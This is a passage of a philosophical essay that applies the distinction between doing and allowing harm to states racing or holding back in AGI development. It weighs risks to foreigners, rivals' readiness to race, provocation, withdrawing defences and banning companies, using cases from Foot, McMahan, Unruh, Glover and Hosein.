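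Even if nobody could trace how the drive led to the deaths, that wouldn't show that the driver merely allowed them. In another of their examples, a magician has a machine with millions of hidden parts, and pressing its button will kill a member of the audience. If you press it, you have killed her, even though nobody knows what goes on inside. Similarly, engineers may be unable to explain how an AI system they released came to kill people, but that would not show that the state had merely allowed the deaths.

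A state that holds back in AI is still acting. Restraint needs laws and inspectors, and it sends engineers into different jobs in different cities, where they meet different people and have different children. Racing and restraint both change who will exist, and both will lead by untraceable routes to deaths that would not otherwise have happened. There is no reason to expect more of these deaths from one than from the other, so they give no reason to choose between the two. If restraint counted as doing nothing, the argument against causing such deaths would support it, but the same argument would forbid building railways.

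MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that people who think not doing harm takes priority over preventing it can avoid the conclusion that they should do as little as possible. They can do so by working to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this would take over a person's whole life. A state that followed the advice could race or hold back, whichever it expected to be better for all later generations, but it would have to give its present citizens much less attention than they are used to.

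Charlotte Unruh's thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (Unruh, 2020), offers a less drastic solution. She first considers whether the priority might not cover remote harms. A mother whose child grows up to poison someone has not done that harm. But the driver knows that her trip will very probably lead to some serious harm, even if she can't know when or to whom. Unruh compares her to someone who could spill an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. The priority surely gives that person a reason not to spill it, so not knowing the details can't excuse the driver.

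Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends the view that doing harm is no harder to justify than merely allowing it, provided that the behaviour raises nobody's ex ante risk. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's one-line summary reverses this condition.) On this view, someone who drives to the supermarket is excused because, for any particular person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. A chemical that contaminates a well does not meet the condition, because it makes everyone who will drink from the well more likely to die.

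This removes the untraceable effects of both racing and restraint from the comparison. The foreseeable dangers remain, and the priority applies to them as long as racing makes someone abroad more likely to suffer harm. But a government that could show that its racing raises no one's risk of harm abroad would no longer have to meet the priority's higher standard.

### Are foreigners safer if a careful state wins?

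Supporters of racing often say that if a careless or brutal government is going to build AGI, people everywhere are better off if a careful one gets there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a moral case for racing, as opposed to a selfish one, needs a claim like this, because the victory has to be much better for the world and not only for the winner. A supporter might argue that liberal democracies are less likely to abuse the power AGI would give them.

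Suppose, in a variant of the invented example, that the rival's carelessness creates a 1 in 250 chance of an accident that kills a million foreigners, or 4,000 expected deaths. If the state races, it takes over part of the rival's role and halves that chance, which leaves 2,000 expected deaths. It also adds 1,000 from the risk of its own accident, so the total is 3,000 and foreigners as a group are safer. But if the rival responds by hurrying and its chance of an accident stays at 1 in 250, the total rises to 5,000.

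Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect the worse result. A state that races gives up some of the care that was supposed to make its victory worthwhile. If it doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A lead is also hard to keep when other states can steal the models. Winning doesn't end the danger either, since later and more powerful systems could still be misused or misaligned. These reasons don't prove that a careful winner would make no difference, but the claim that it would depends on a state being able to race without becoming much less careful.

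A leading state might add that, because its earlier work helped create the danger, it must now race on to build the defences. Philosophers who discuss letting oneself do harm have a similar case. This morning you put poison in a teapot from which five people will drink this afternoon, and you can warn them in time only by driving along a narrow mountain path and running over an unconscious stranger who is lying there. You have an especially strong duty to warn the five, since otherwise you will have killed them, but it still seems that you may not run over the stranger. If that is right, creating a danger does not entitle a state to put other people at risk to remove it.

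Even if the total risk falls, some people's risk may rise. If hospitals in Mexico ran on American systems and hospitals in Central Asia on Chinese ones, a safer Chinese programme and a more hurried American one would protect patients in Central Asia at the expense of patients in Mexico. Unruh's condition concerns each person's risk, not the average, so the patients in Mexico could still appeal to the priority. Hardly any policy of a large state could meet the condition if it is taken strictly, because almost every such policy makes somebody slightly less safe. Unruh also allows people a limited permission to impose risks through everyday behaviour, but racing to build AGI is hardly everyday behaviour.

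MacAskill and Mogensen think that lowering the risk to every person abroad would not be enough to justify racing. Their example is again the ambulance that runs people over. Suppose everyone in the town is as likely as anyone else to walk on its roads and to need a hospital, so that everyone is more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it. They think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. But if we judge the risk as of the time the town buys the ambulance, Unruh's principle seems to imply that the usual extra reason against killing the pedestrian doesn't apply.

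Racing is easier to defend than this case in one respect. The ambulance kills pedestrians because someone designed it to, whereas an AI accident would be a malfunction. Ordinary ambulances also sometimes kill pedestrians, and nobody thinks towns should do without them. But a town that told its drivers to skip brake checks so they could reach patients before a competing service would be harder to defend, even if it saved lives on balance. Its residents could ask why it had not kept the ambulances and checked the brakes too. Foreigners can likewise ask a racing state why it does not develop AI more carefully, unless it has shown that it could not be careful and still win.

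### Whether foreigners have agreed

A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him, even if the operation improves his chances. Quinn defends the priority of not doing harm over preventing it by arguing that a person has a say over his own body, so others may not harm him unless he wishes it. A state that endangers foreigners for their own good has likewise made the decision for them. They still have a complaint, though a weaker one than if the state had made them less safe overall.

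Consent can't mean the agreement of every person abroad, because one refusal could then stop a project, and the same rule would have stopped the first airlines. Governments can agree on behalf of their citizens, though this works badly for people whose government doesn't represent them. Even this has hardly begun. The AI talks that opened in the autumn of 2026 are between the United States and China, and the people of Peru and Kenya are not represented in them. Compensation, which Nozick considered as a condition for imposing risks, can't help much either, because after 100 million deaths there might be nobody able to pay it and few left to receive it.

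Leaders who believe the world is safer if they win could publish their estimate of the risks and ask other governments whether they accept those risks, perhaps in return for inspections or a share in the safety research. Racing makes this harder because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, it rewards secrecy, since competitors copy any good idea they see. Foreign governments can't judge a risk that the laboratories keep from them.

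## Does it matter that the rival would race anyway, or who began the race?

A government could accept that racing endangers people abroad and still see no reason to stop. It might argue that if it held back, its rival would build the same systems and foreigners would be in the same danger. Trump made a short version of this argument when he remarked that China will have AI if the United States doesn't, and arms dealers have long defended their sales in the same way.

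In its strongest form, the argument assumes that only the first state to build a certain system can cause a certain accident, because nobody will need to build it twice. It also assumes that if this state does not build the system, the rival certainly will, just as soon and just as carefully. A farmer in Peru would then have the same chance of dying whichever state races, so racing would take nothing from him that he would otherwise have kept.

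### Harm that would have happened anyway

Some definitions of doing harm would support this defence. On one of them, an agent does a harm only if it would not have happened in his absence. Frances Howard-Snyder gives a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, in which an SS officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have tortured the prisoner in the same way at the same time. The definition implies that Franz merely allowed the death, although he obviously killed the man. Howard-Snyder adds that Hans's readiness "in no way diminishes Franz's wrongdoing".

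Howard-Snyder used a similar case against Bennett. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor, and a second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan fires and Victor dies. Victor would also have died if Sassan had done almost anything else, so Bennett's test implies that Sassan didn't do the harm. Bennett suggested that Sassan at least made Victor die slightly sooner. Howard-Snyder answered by changing the case so that Baxter's shot would have killed Victor at exactly the same moment, though Sassan was still the one who shot him.

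A state whose laboratory releases a lethal system is in the same position as Sassan. On Woollard's account the state does the harm, because an unbroken chain runs from the laboratory to the victims whatever the rival was about to do. Foot and Quinn would also say that the state does the harm. The rival's readiness to race therefore does not make this a case of allowing harm.

Sassan knew about Baxter and could have turned his gun on him instead, but he put the thought aside because he wanted Victor dead. Someone who offers the excuse that another person would have done it anyway leaves out the possibility of stopping that person. States have gentler ways of stopping a rival, such as negotiation.

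### Whether a ready replacement makes the harm easier to justify

Franz and Sassan both wanted their victims dead, and their wickedness may make it hard to see whatever difference Hans and Baxter make. A racing government has better motives. It could admit that it would be doing the harm and argue only that causing a death needs less justification if the death would have happened anyway.

The philosopher Scott Hill offers a case that suggests the opposite. A man finds his young cousin already drowning and, instead of leaving him to die, kills him. The boy would have died anyway, yet Hill thinks this is worse than what Smith did in Rachels's example, because Smith couldn't have merely let his cousin die. But Hill's killer is malicious too, so the case doesn't settle how to judge a well-meaning government.

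In a 1975 essay, published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), Jonathan Glover discussed a better-motivated agent. A scientist takes a job in chemical weapons research because somebody else would take it if he didn't, though he thinks it would be better if his country did no such research. Glover defends the consequentialist view that an act "isn't wrong" if it would make no difference, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) puts it. But he thinks acts make no difference less often than people suppose. A scientist who turns the job down can do useful research that the other applicants might not have chosen, and his refusal may make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues.

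Small effects can also reinforce themselves in what Glover calls a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. He concedes that an obscure scientist with a large family to support may have too little influence for such effects to matter, whereas a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A superpower deciding whether to race has influence much more like Russell's.

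Glover also has an answer to a state that calls its own contribution too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where each of a hundred villagers has a plate of a hundred beans. Every bandit takes one bean from each plate. No villager can notice what any single bandit has done to him, but the villagers all go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a state that is one of many speeding up a breakdown of institutions would be responsible for its share.

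Critics of Glover think it matters who causes a harm, even when the result is the same. Bernard Williams imagined a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians. If the traveller shoots one, the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought it far from obvious that the traveller should shoot. Glover replies that a man who refuses in order to preserve his integrity keeps his own hands clean by letting other people suffer. He compares such a man to an old woman in a Dostoevsky story, whom an angel is pulling out of a burning lake with an onion. When other sinners catch hold of her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

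The comparison would be fair to a government that held back only to avoid doing wrong itself while its citizens were attacked. It is less fair to foreigners who ask a state not to endanger them, because they are complaining about what would happen to their bodies, not about the state's virtue.

If the soldiers offered the traveller only money to shoot a man they would otherwise shoot themselves, most people would say he must refuse, even though the man would die at the same moment either way. Williams's case is hard because shooting one man would save nineteen others. The fact that a harm would happen anyway does not seem enough to justify doing it, but it may help justify it if the act also saves people. A racing state will say that it is saving its own citizens.

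This answer gets some support from Kamm's point that someone whom an agent lets die loses only life he would have had with that agent's help. If the rival was sure to cause the same accident, the farmer in Peru could have lived only if this state had stopped the rival, so he too loses only what its help would have given him. But Kamm also relies on the fact that saving someone means interfering with the agent, and a state that is asked not to release a dangerous system is not being asked for help.

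Unruh's principle supports the racing state's case more directly. If the rival would certainly have created the same danger, racing raises nobody's ex ante risk. The priority of negative duties would therefore not apply, even though the state would still be doing the harm.

Suppose that in the invented example only the winner of the race can cause the accident, and that if this state holds back there is a 70% chance that the rival takes its place. Restraint then leads to 700 expected deaths abroad as well as the 5,000 at home. If every death in the state's own accident carries the extra weight *w*, racing counts as 1,000 × *w* deaths and restraint as 5,700, so restraint is better when *w* is above 5.7. If the extra weight applies only to the 300 deaths that racing adds, racing counts as 700 + 300 × *w* deaths, and restraint is better only when *w* is above about 16.7. If the rival were certain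 to step in, racing would add no deaths abroad, so with the weight applied only to added deaths, no value of *w* would favour restraint.

### Why racing looks like the only sensible choice

The prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to supporters of racing seems to show that the rival would race anyway. They then revise its payoffs twice. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the rival's are the mirror image.

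| | As supporters of racing see it | After raising the risks of a race | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, by 4 to 3 or by 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The rival faces the same payoffs, so it will race too.

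Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both states race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of catastrophe. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival that steals models or sabotages data centres may prevent the leader from getting far enough ahead to dominate. On the revised payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but does better by racing if its rival races. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, the payoff when both race might need to be lower than the payoff when only the rival races, and a state could have reason to hold back even if its rival raced.

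Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that the table treats the rival's choice as fixed. A state that races gives its opponents reason to think that they must race to avoid domination and that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that holds back can also act to keep its rival from racing. It can offer cooperation, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer, or it can use deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but they fear that it could escalate, even to nuclear war.

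Suppose the payoffs were real quantities and racing was certain to make the rival race. With the payoffs in the first column, racing would bring 2, while holding back would bring 3 if the rival also held back and 0 if it didn't. Holding back would then be better on average if the chance of the rival racing anyway was below one in three. With the payoffs in the last column, racing would bring only 1, and the limit would rise to two in three. Because the payoffs only rank the outcomes, these fractions shouldn't guide policy, but they show that a state can have a selfish reason to hold back without being sure that its rival will.

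Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think no state can ever be certain of this.

### What is known about China

In 2025 there was little evidence that China was racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support for the idea in China's public rhetoric or investment. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that the Communist Party treated AI as one priority among several and was mostly interested in particular applications. He also repeats the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the congressional commission that called for an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project cited no evidence about the Chinese government's intentions.

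The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In September, according to Rao (2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*), Beijing rejected the American calls for a slowdown, although its minister of state security had just published an essay on six risks from AI, including one to the regime's security. A few weeks after the Shenzhen summit, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount" (Free Press Journal, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, and he wanted incident reporting to be mandatory.

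Some of the warnings have become stronger. In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* wrote that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers take the article as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The same post describes Chinese laboratories talking openly about AI that improves itself, but jacquesthibs has the impression that they expect AGI but not superintelligence. If that is right, they have less reason to think the winner could dominate everyone else, and so less reason to race.

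Xi Jinping asked in Shenzhen for coordination with the United States to keep AI under human control (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). At a conference in July he had said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). China is behind in the most advanced AI, so it gains from these principles whether or not its leaders believe in them.

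None of this shows that China would race no matter what. A country can refuse to slow down because it wants economic growth, without mainly aiming to be first or accepting less safety to do so. China also refused while the United States was itself refusing to slow down, so its refusals are little evidence of what it would do if the United States held back. They do make it unlikely that China will hold back simply because American executives have asked it to.

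Calls for a slowdown may not reassure Beijing. Chinese experts cited in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who don't are both trying to contain China. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was drawing on the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, so this is weak evidence of what officials privately believe. But a request to slow down is bound to look suspicious from a country that is also restricting chip exports.

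Supporters of racing usually reply that China would race whatever the United States did, and some conclude that diplomacy is not worth trying. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay did much to spread this view, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". If so, wrongly trusting China could do far more harm than wrongly distrusting it. Treasury Secretary Bessent takes a milder view. In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, he says that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, but he still argues for talks.

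The difficulty with Aschenbrenner's reasoning is that wrongly distrusting China could be just as harmful, because it might start a race nobody else had planned. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind could come to tolerate a more than 10% chance of losing control of AI. The racing state can rely on Unruh's principle to set the priority aside only if it is certain that China would race anyway, and nobody should be certain about China in either direction.

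### Whether provoking a rival is doing harm

Suppose the rival began racing only because the first state did, and an AI system it had rushed to build then killed people in a third country. By the test in *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, the first state would not have killed them. The rival's leaders chose to race, and the first state neither encouraged them nor deliberately supplied them with the means. It may have tried hard to keep the means from them, as the United States does with advanced chips. Similarly, in criminal law, provocation may reduce a killer's guilt but does not normally make the person who provoked him a killer.

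Racing, however, provokes a rival by frightening it rather than insulting it. In Scott v Shepherd, an English case of 1773, a man threw a lit firework into a crowded market. Two people in turn threw it on to protect themselves and the goods on the stalls, and it exploded in the face of a third. The court held the first thrower liable because the others had acted only to save themselves. A rival that races because it reasonably fears domination is in a similar position to the two who threw the firework on, but one that races for profit or prestige is not.

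The comparison makes the rival's excuse look stronger than it is. The people in the market had seconds to act, but a government has months or years, in which it can propose talks or build defences that endanger nobody else. Both states would therefore be responsible for deaths in a third country. The provoking state seems closer to being complicit in the harm than to doing it.

Deaths from a rival's programme still count against racing if racing provoked the rival. Suppose a state's racing causes 1,000 expected deaths abroad and also provokes a rival whose programme adds another 1,000. Even if the provoked deaths carry no extra weight, racing now counts as 1,000 × *w* + 1,000, against 5,000 for restraint. Restraint is then better when *w* is above 4, instead of above 5.

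*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses a similar problem facing OpenMind, a company that leads the field in whole-brain emulation, or building digital copies of brains. One defence of mistreating the copies is that OpenMind's competitors would do so anyway. The paper calls this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling", because if every company reasoned this way, together they would create the competition each feared. It also argues that the front runner has a special burden not to contribute to such a race. The leader in AI seems to have a similar burden, since the others are reacting mainly to what it does.

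### The state that began the race

It may be impossible to say exactly when a race began. But an American commission recommended one in 2024, and in a 2025 plan the US government promised to win it. At the time, there was little sign that China was racing to AGI. If there is a race now, the United States can't easily say that it only followed China.

The state that began a race may still be able to stop dangers it has already set in motion. If the woman who poisoned the teapot this morning doesn't warn the people about to drink, the philosopher Jason Hanna says she is failing to prevent her earlier act from becoming a killing, rather than killing them now. Hanna compares this with ordinary failures to help. If she can either warn one person who is about to drink or save five strangers from drowning, she seems to be required to warn the one, though she should have saved the five if she had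 not poisoned the tea. So stopping one's own past act from killing matters more than ordinary rescue, but not enough to permit running over the stranger on the mountain path.

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify this middle position. If what matters is what an agent does now, it is mysterious why the present should be so important. If what matters is that the harm comes from oneself, then a special concern to prevent it has, Persson writes, "an air of repulsive moral self-indulgence". The objection resembles Glover's complaint about clean hands. The victim's point of view again provides part of an answer, because the man with the teacup can ask the woman, and nobody else, to undo what she has done to him.

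Much depends on whether the state still controls its AI system. A state that leaves a dangerous system running for the sake of the results is doing the harm now, like the passenger in Quinn's example who could stop the train. If copies of the system have spread beyond its control, the state is like the woman with the teapot. Its engineers might have to fix the flaw that threatens one foreign hospital before they help five hospitals with a rival's system. They would not be permitted to launch a second, barely tested system to hunt down the first if the second was likely to kill people elsewhere.

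The state can often prevent much of the harm with a warning, which injures no one. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would suit this purpose, but Free Press Journal describes its status as unclear, and Gong Ke says the two sides have yet to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Warnings to countries outside the channel would need another route.

States keep the debts and treaties of earlier governments, so it would be odd if a new government could disown the dangers of a system its predecessor released. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Unruh's view that such cases are common wherever past conduct still has effects, as when a country decides whether to limit climate change caused by its own earlier emissions.

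The state may also have endangered its own citizens. Suppose its racing frightened a rival into building AI weapons that now threaten the state's cities. The government might argue that it must keep racing because its people are in danger and it is partly to blame. Hosein's harpoon case is a counterexample to this argument, since even the man who helped to sink the raft may not drive over the man in the road. The government's responsibility gives it a stronger reason to protect its citizens than its special duties alone would. It can do so by making hospitals and power grids harder to attack, or by offering its rival concessions it would otherwise have refused. But having helped create the danger does not give the government any more right to use people abroad as a means of escaping it.

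A state that raced only because its rival did has a legitimate complaint against that rival. It may be entitled to ask the state that began the race to slow down first, or to bear more of the burden of an agreement. But it has no such complaint against bystanders who threatened neither country, such as a nurse in Kenya.

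## Does a state that holds back merely allow harm to its own citizens?

Suppose a country has no AI system for stopping intrusions into its hospitals' networks, because its government never paid for one and no company there wanted to build it. A rival uses a system it has built for attacking such networks to shut down the hospitals, and patients die. Foot, Quinn and Woollard would all say that the rival has done the harm and the government has only allowed it.

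Alan Donagan's definition of the distinction gives the same result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donagan asks what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act, for instance because he was asleep. If the harm would have happened anyway, the agent allowed it. A government that was unable to act would not have built the defensive system either, and the patients would still have died.

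That doesn't excuse the government. Bennett thought that only confusion could lead someone to equate "I could have prevented it" with "I had nothing to do with it". A government needs a good reason to leave hospitals exposed, and protecting foreigners from a dangerous accident may be one.

But a country that already leads in AI has to act in order to hold back. It may have to shut down systems that protect people now, or forbid its companies to build new ones. It may also offer technology to its rival as part of a deal. These policies are harder to classify as doing or allowing harm.

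### Giving up a lead

Suppose instead that the government already runs a system that detects intrusions into hospital networks. It decides that AI this capable is too dangerous to keep and shuts the system down, and the rival then attacks. The government has removed a barrier to harm.

On McMahan's test, someone who withdraws a barrier merely allows the harm if he provided the barrier himself and it either needs more from him to keep working or is not working yet. Otherwise he does the harm. In his main example, a person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter who has placed a net below moves it to save five others. The firefighter provided the net and it had not yet caught anyone, so he lets the jumper die. An enemy who takes the net away kills the jumper, because the enemy did not provide it. McMahan also gives the example of the accountant who is about to sign away a tenth of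 your income. The money is yours and has not yet reached the poor village, so you only allow the deaths if you stop the payment.

A lead in AI easily passes the second part of the test, because it disappears unless people keep working on it. McMahan also counts a barrier as needing more from its provider if it uses up the provider's resources, even when nobody has to do anything to keep it going. The intrusion detector meets this condition because it uses electricity and the time of engineers who could be working on something else. A defensive project that the state cancels halfway also passes, since it is not working yet. A finished protection that needs no further work or resources would fail. If state engineers had repaired a flaw in the hospitals' software, for example, putting the flaw back would be doing harm, even though the state made the repair.

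The first part is harder to apply, because it is not obvious who provided the lead. In the United States, private companies did most of the work. If the government forces a company to delete a model that is protecting hospitals, it removes a barrier that somebody else provided, and by McMahan's test it does harm. McMahan accepts that one agent can act for another, or that several can act as a team, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the net. A company might form a team with the government if it agrees to shut down its model, but not if it only gives in to a court order.

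Even if the state built the system, it used taxpayers' money, so citizens could say that they paid for it and the state was only looking after it. The state could reply that citizens authorised it to act for them and to decide how to spend that money. This reply is more convincing if parliament voted for the shutdown than if a minister ordered it in secret. Even then, it is awkward to tell patients who voted against the shutdown that they withdrew their own protection.

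*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) objects to the test itself. The test depends on which resources "properly belong" to the provider, and the paper argues that these are simply the ones he is permitted to use as he likes. It suggests that McMahan classes some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible. If so, the fact that they are cases of letting die can't explain why they are permissible.

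By the critics' definition, you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision. They apply this to Tony Bland, an English patient in a persistent vegetative state. In 1993 the Law Lords authorised the removal of his feeding tube and regarded this as letting him die. The critics think that removing the tube caused his death, whereas not replacing his bag of food when it ran out would have been letting him die. By the same reasoning, a government that switches off its detector causes the deaths that follow, but one that stops paying for updates, so that the detector eventually becomes useless, only allows them.

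It seems unlikely that much depends on which of these methods a government uses. The critics agree, because they reject the moral importance of the distinction. They call it absurd that someone could be permitted never to give aid but forbidden to withdraw it. That seems right about a stranger who helps out of kindness, but it is less clear for a government, which may never have been permitted to leave its hospitals undefended. McMahan also suggests, in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), that the better we understand the distinction, the less well grounded the intuitions behind it may seem.

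### Other views of removed barriers

Rickless holds that removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, whoever provided the barrier. On his view, a passer-by who moves the firefighter's net from under one person to save five only lets the one die. A government that deleted a company's model to prevent accidents would also only be allowing a later attack that the model would have stopped. But Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier. Anyone who holds a view like Rickless's therefore has to explain why shooting someone is still doing harm.

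Rickless's treatment of one case may provide part of the answer. Someone pulls a lever that opens the trapdoor under an innocent man with a noose round his neck. Rickless counts this as doing harm because nothing was threatening the man until the trapdoor opened, so pulling the lever starts a harmful sequence. The same reasoning might apply to a government whose rival has no thought of attacking until it sees that the defences are down. But the man on the gallows is bound to fall once the trapdoor opens, while the rival's leaders can still decide not to attack.

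Another difficulty for Rickless's view is that people make plans around barriers. *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* (2015), which criticizes the view, argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people have acted on a reasonable belief that the barrier would stay in place. Hospitals that had connected all their equipment to the internet because the government promised to defend it could make this complaint. Their complaint would be much weaker if the government had announced the shutdown two years in advance and helped them disconnect.

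Matthew Hanser puts removing a barrier in a separate category, which he calls preventing people from being saved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this is no worse than letting people die, other things being equal, but is worse if the resources the victims need don't belong to the agent. His view therefore raises the same question about ownership as McMahan's.

Hall (2008), in *Doing Harm, Allowing Harm, and Denying Resources*, proposes a different third category, denying people resources. Whether this is wrong depends largely on who has a right to the resource, which is not true of pushing a boulder onto a stranger or failing to stop one. Hall also thinks that people have rights against being harmed before any government exists, whereas a political society can distribute resources.

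This fits a publicly funded intrusion detector better than the other accounts do. The government has to decide whether hospitals, banks or power stations get it first, and it can decide unfairly. If it withdraws the protection, citizens can complain that it denied them something they were entitled to, but not that it attacked them. Foreigners whose hospitals were shut down by the state's own runaway system would have that stronger complaint.

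Whether restraint counts as doing or allowing harm can decide the invented example, in which racing led to 1,000 expected deaths abroad and restraint to 5,000 at home. If giving up the lead is doing harm, the deaths at home also carry the extra weight *w*. Racing then counts as 1,000 × *w* deaths and restraint as 5,000 × *w*, so the state should race whatever *w* is. If giving up the lead is instead removing a barrier, and that has its own weight between those of doing and allowing, restraint is better only when that weight is less than a fifth of *w*.

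These sums apply only if the state has to shut down its defences to make foreigners safer, which is often untrue. A detector that monitors hospital networks poses little danger to anyone abroad. A government could keep it running while stopping work on more powerful models. It would then mostly be failing to build new protection rather than removing protection people already had.

### Forbidding companies to build

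If a ban like the one in the Casar-Sanders bill stopped a company from finishing a system that would have defended hospitals, Hanser's phrase "preventing people from being saved" would describe the ban exactly. By McMahan's test, the ban looks like doing harm, because the blocked protection would have come from the company, not the government.

Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* discusses a similar complaint about laws that limit self-help, meaning people enforcing rights themselves. In one example, a divorced mother has lost custody of her son and has good reason to believe that his father is abusing him. The law forbids her to rescue him herself, so she contacts the authorities. They act too slowly, and the boy suffers serious brain damage that she might have prevented. One might think that the state is complicit, like someone who ties a man's hands while another person attacks him.

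Hosein thinks limits that apply fairly to everyone and make everyone safer do not wrong the unlucky people who are harmed anyway. He adds that these people could complain at most about harms they could have fended off if the law had let them. Hardly any citizen could have built a defence against a rival's AI, so a ban stops a company that might have protected citizens, rather than stopping citizens from protecting themselves.

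Whether Hosein's defence covers an AI ban depends on whom the ban makes safer. If it lowers the risk that a domestic system escapes control and kills people at home, citizens gain some safety in return for being more exposed to a rival, much as they do from limits on self-help. A ban that protected only foreigners would leave citizens more exposed to the rival without making them safer in any other way.

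The government could still argue that the company had no right to build the system. If a passenger in Driver grabs the car keys to stop the driver from running over the injured man, she prevents the rescue of the five. But it would be strange to say that she killed them, because the driver was not permitted to save them in that way. The argument gets weaker as the danger abroad gets smaller. If the banned system endangered nobody, the government would be more like someone who locks up a lifeguard.

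A government that blocks private protection also takes on a stronger duty to protect people itself. Hosein mentions prisoners, whom a state may lock up but must then feed and keep safe from other inmates. A government that forbids companies to build AI for defence likewise ought to offer citizens some other protection, such as hospital equipment that still works without a network. If it imposes the ban and offers nothing in its place, it has a much worse excuse after an attack than a government that never interfered.

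### Selling or giving technology to the rival

A state that holds back may also help its rival, though restraint doesn't require it. A state that slows down may have chips to sell, and one that wants an agreement may offer technology in return for a promise. If the rival then used the chips or technology to attack, the state would have contributed to the harm to its citizens rather than merely allowing it.

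A state would come closer to complicity by supplying the means of an attack than by removing a barrier to one. A government that gave a rival a model for breaking into hospital networks, knowing the rival planned to use it, would be like a dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictatorship. Selling ordinary chips is different, because most buyers use them for other things and the seller may have no reason to expect an attack.

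Lifting an export ban is even less direct. The government put up this barrier and has to keep enforcing it, so by McMahan's test it merely allows what happens when it stops. Companies, rather than the government, supply the chips. But a government that arranged the sale or took a share of the proceeds could hardly claim that it had only lifted a ban.

The United States and China may exchange methods for testing AI models. Sharing these methods could make a rival's accidents less likely, which may protect citizens as well as foreigners, but it could also help the rival find out what its models can attack. If the exchange makes every citizen less likely to die, Unruh's principle implies that no citizen has a special complaint against it based on the priority of negative duties.

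### Does delay kill?

Some opponents of a slowdown argue that it kills people even if no rival attacks, because it withholds the benefits of AI. In a 2023 manifesto, the American investor Marc Andreessen wrote that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them had people not held it back.

Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and people who want to slow AI down don't want patients to die. But people can kill without meaning to, so the claim that delay kills could still be true even if delay isn't murder. A more careful version of the claim might be that if AI would find a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 citizens a year, a policy that delays the cure by a year leads to 100,000 deaths, and a government that knows this is answerable for them.

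How the government delays the cure matters. If it declines to fund the research, it fails to prevent the disease from killing patients. If it forbids a company to train the AI model that would have found the cure, it prevents patients from being saved. Quinn and Bennett would probably count the ban as doing harm, because the government acted. Rickless would count it as allowing harm, because the disease was already under way.

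Withdrawing a medical system that patients already depend on comes closest to killing. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes a machine that gives a dying man a drug to which his body has adapted. If someone switches the machine off, he dies of shock rather than of his disease. McMahan's critics say that switching it off clearly causes his death, because it creates a new cause of death. Similarly, suppose a hospital has dismissed its radiologists because software reads the scans. If a government banned the software overnight, some patients would die for lack of a service they would have had if the software had never existed.

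A government can hold back by stopping the largest training runs while leaving diagnostic software alone, so the objection applies mainly to cures that only the most advanced systems could find.

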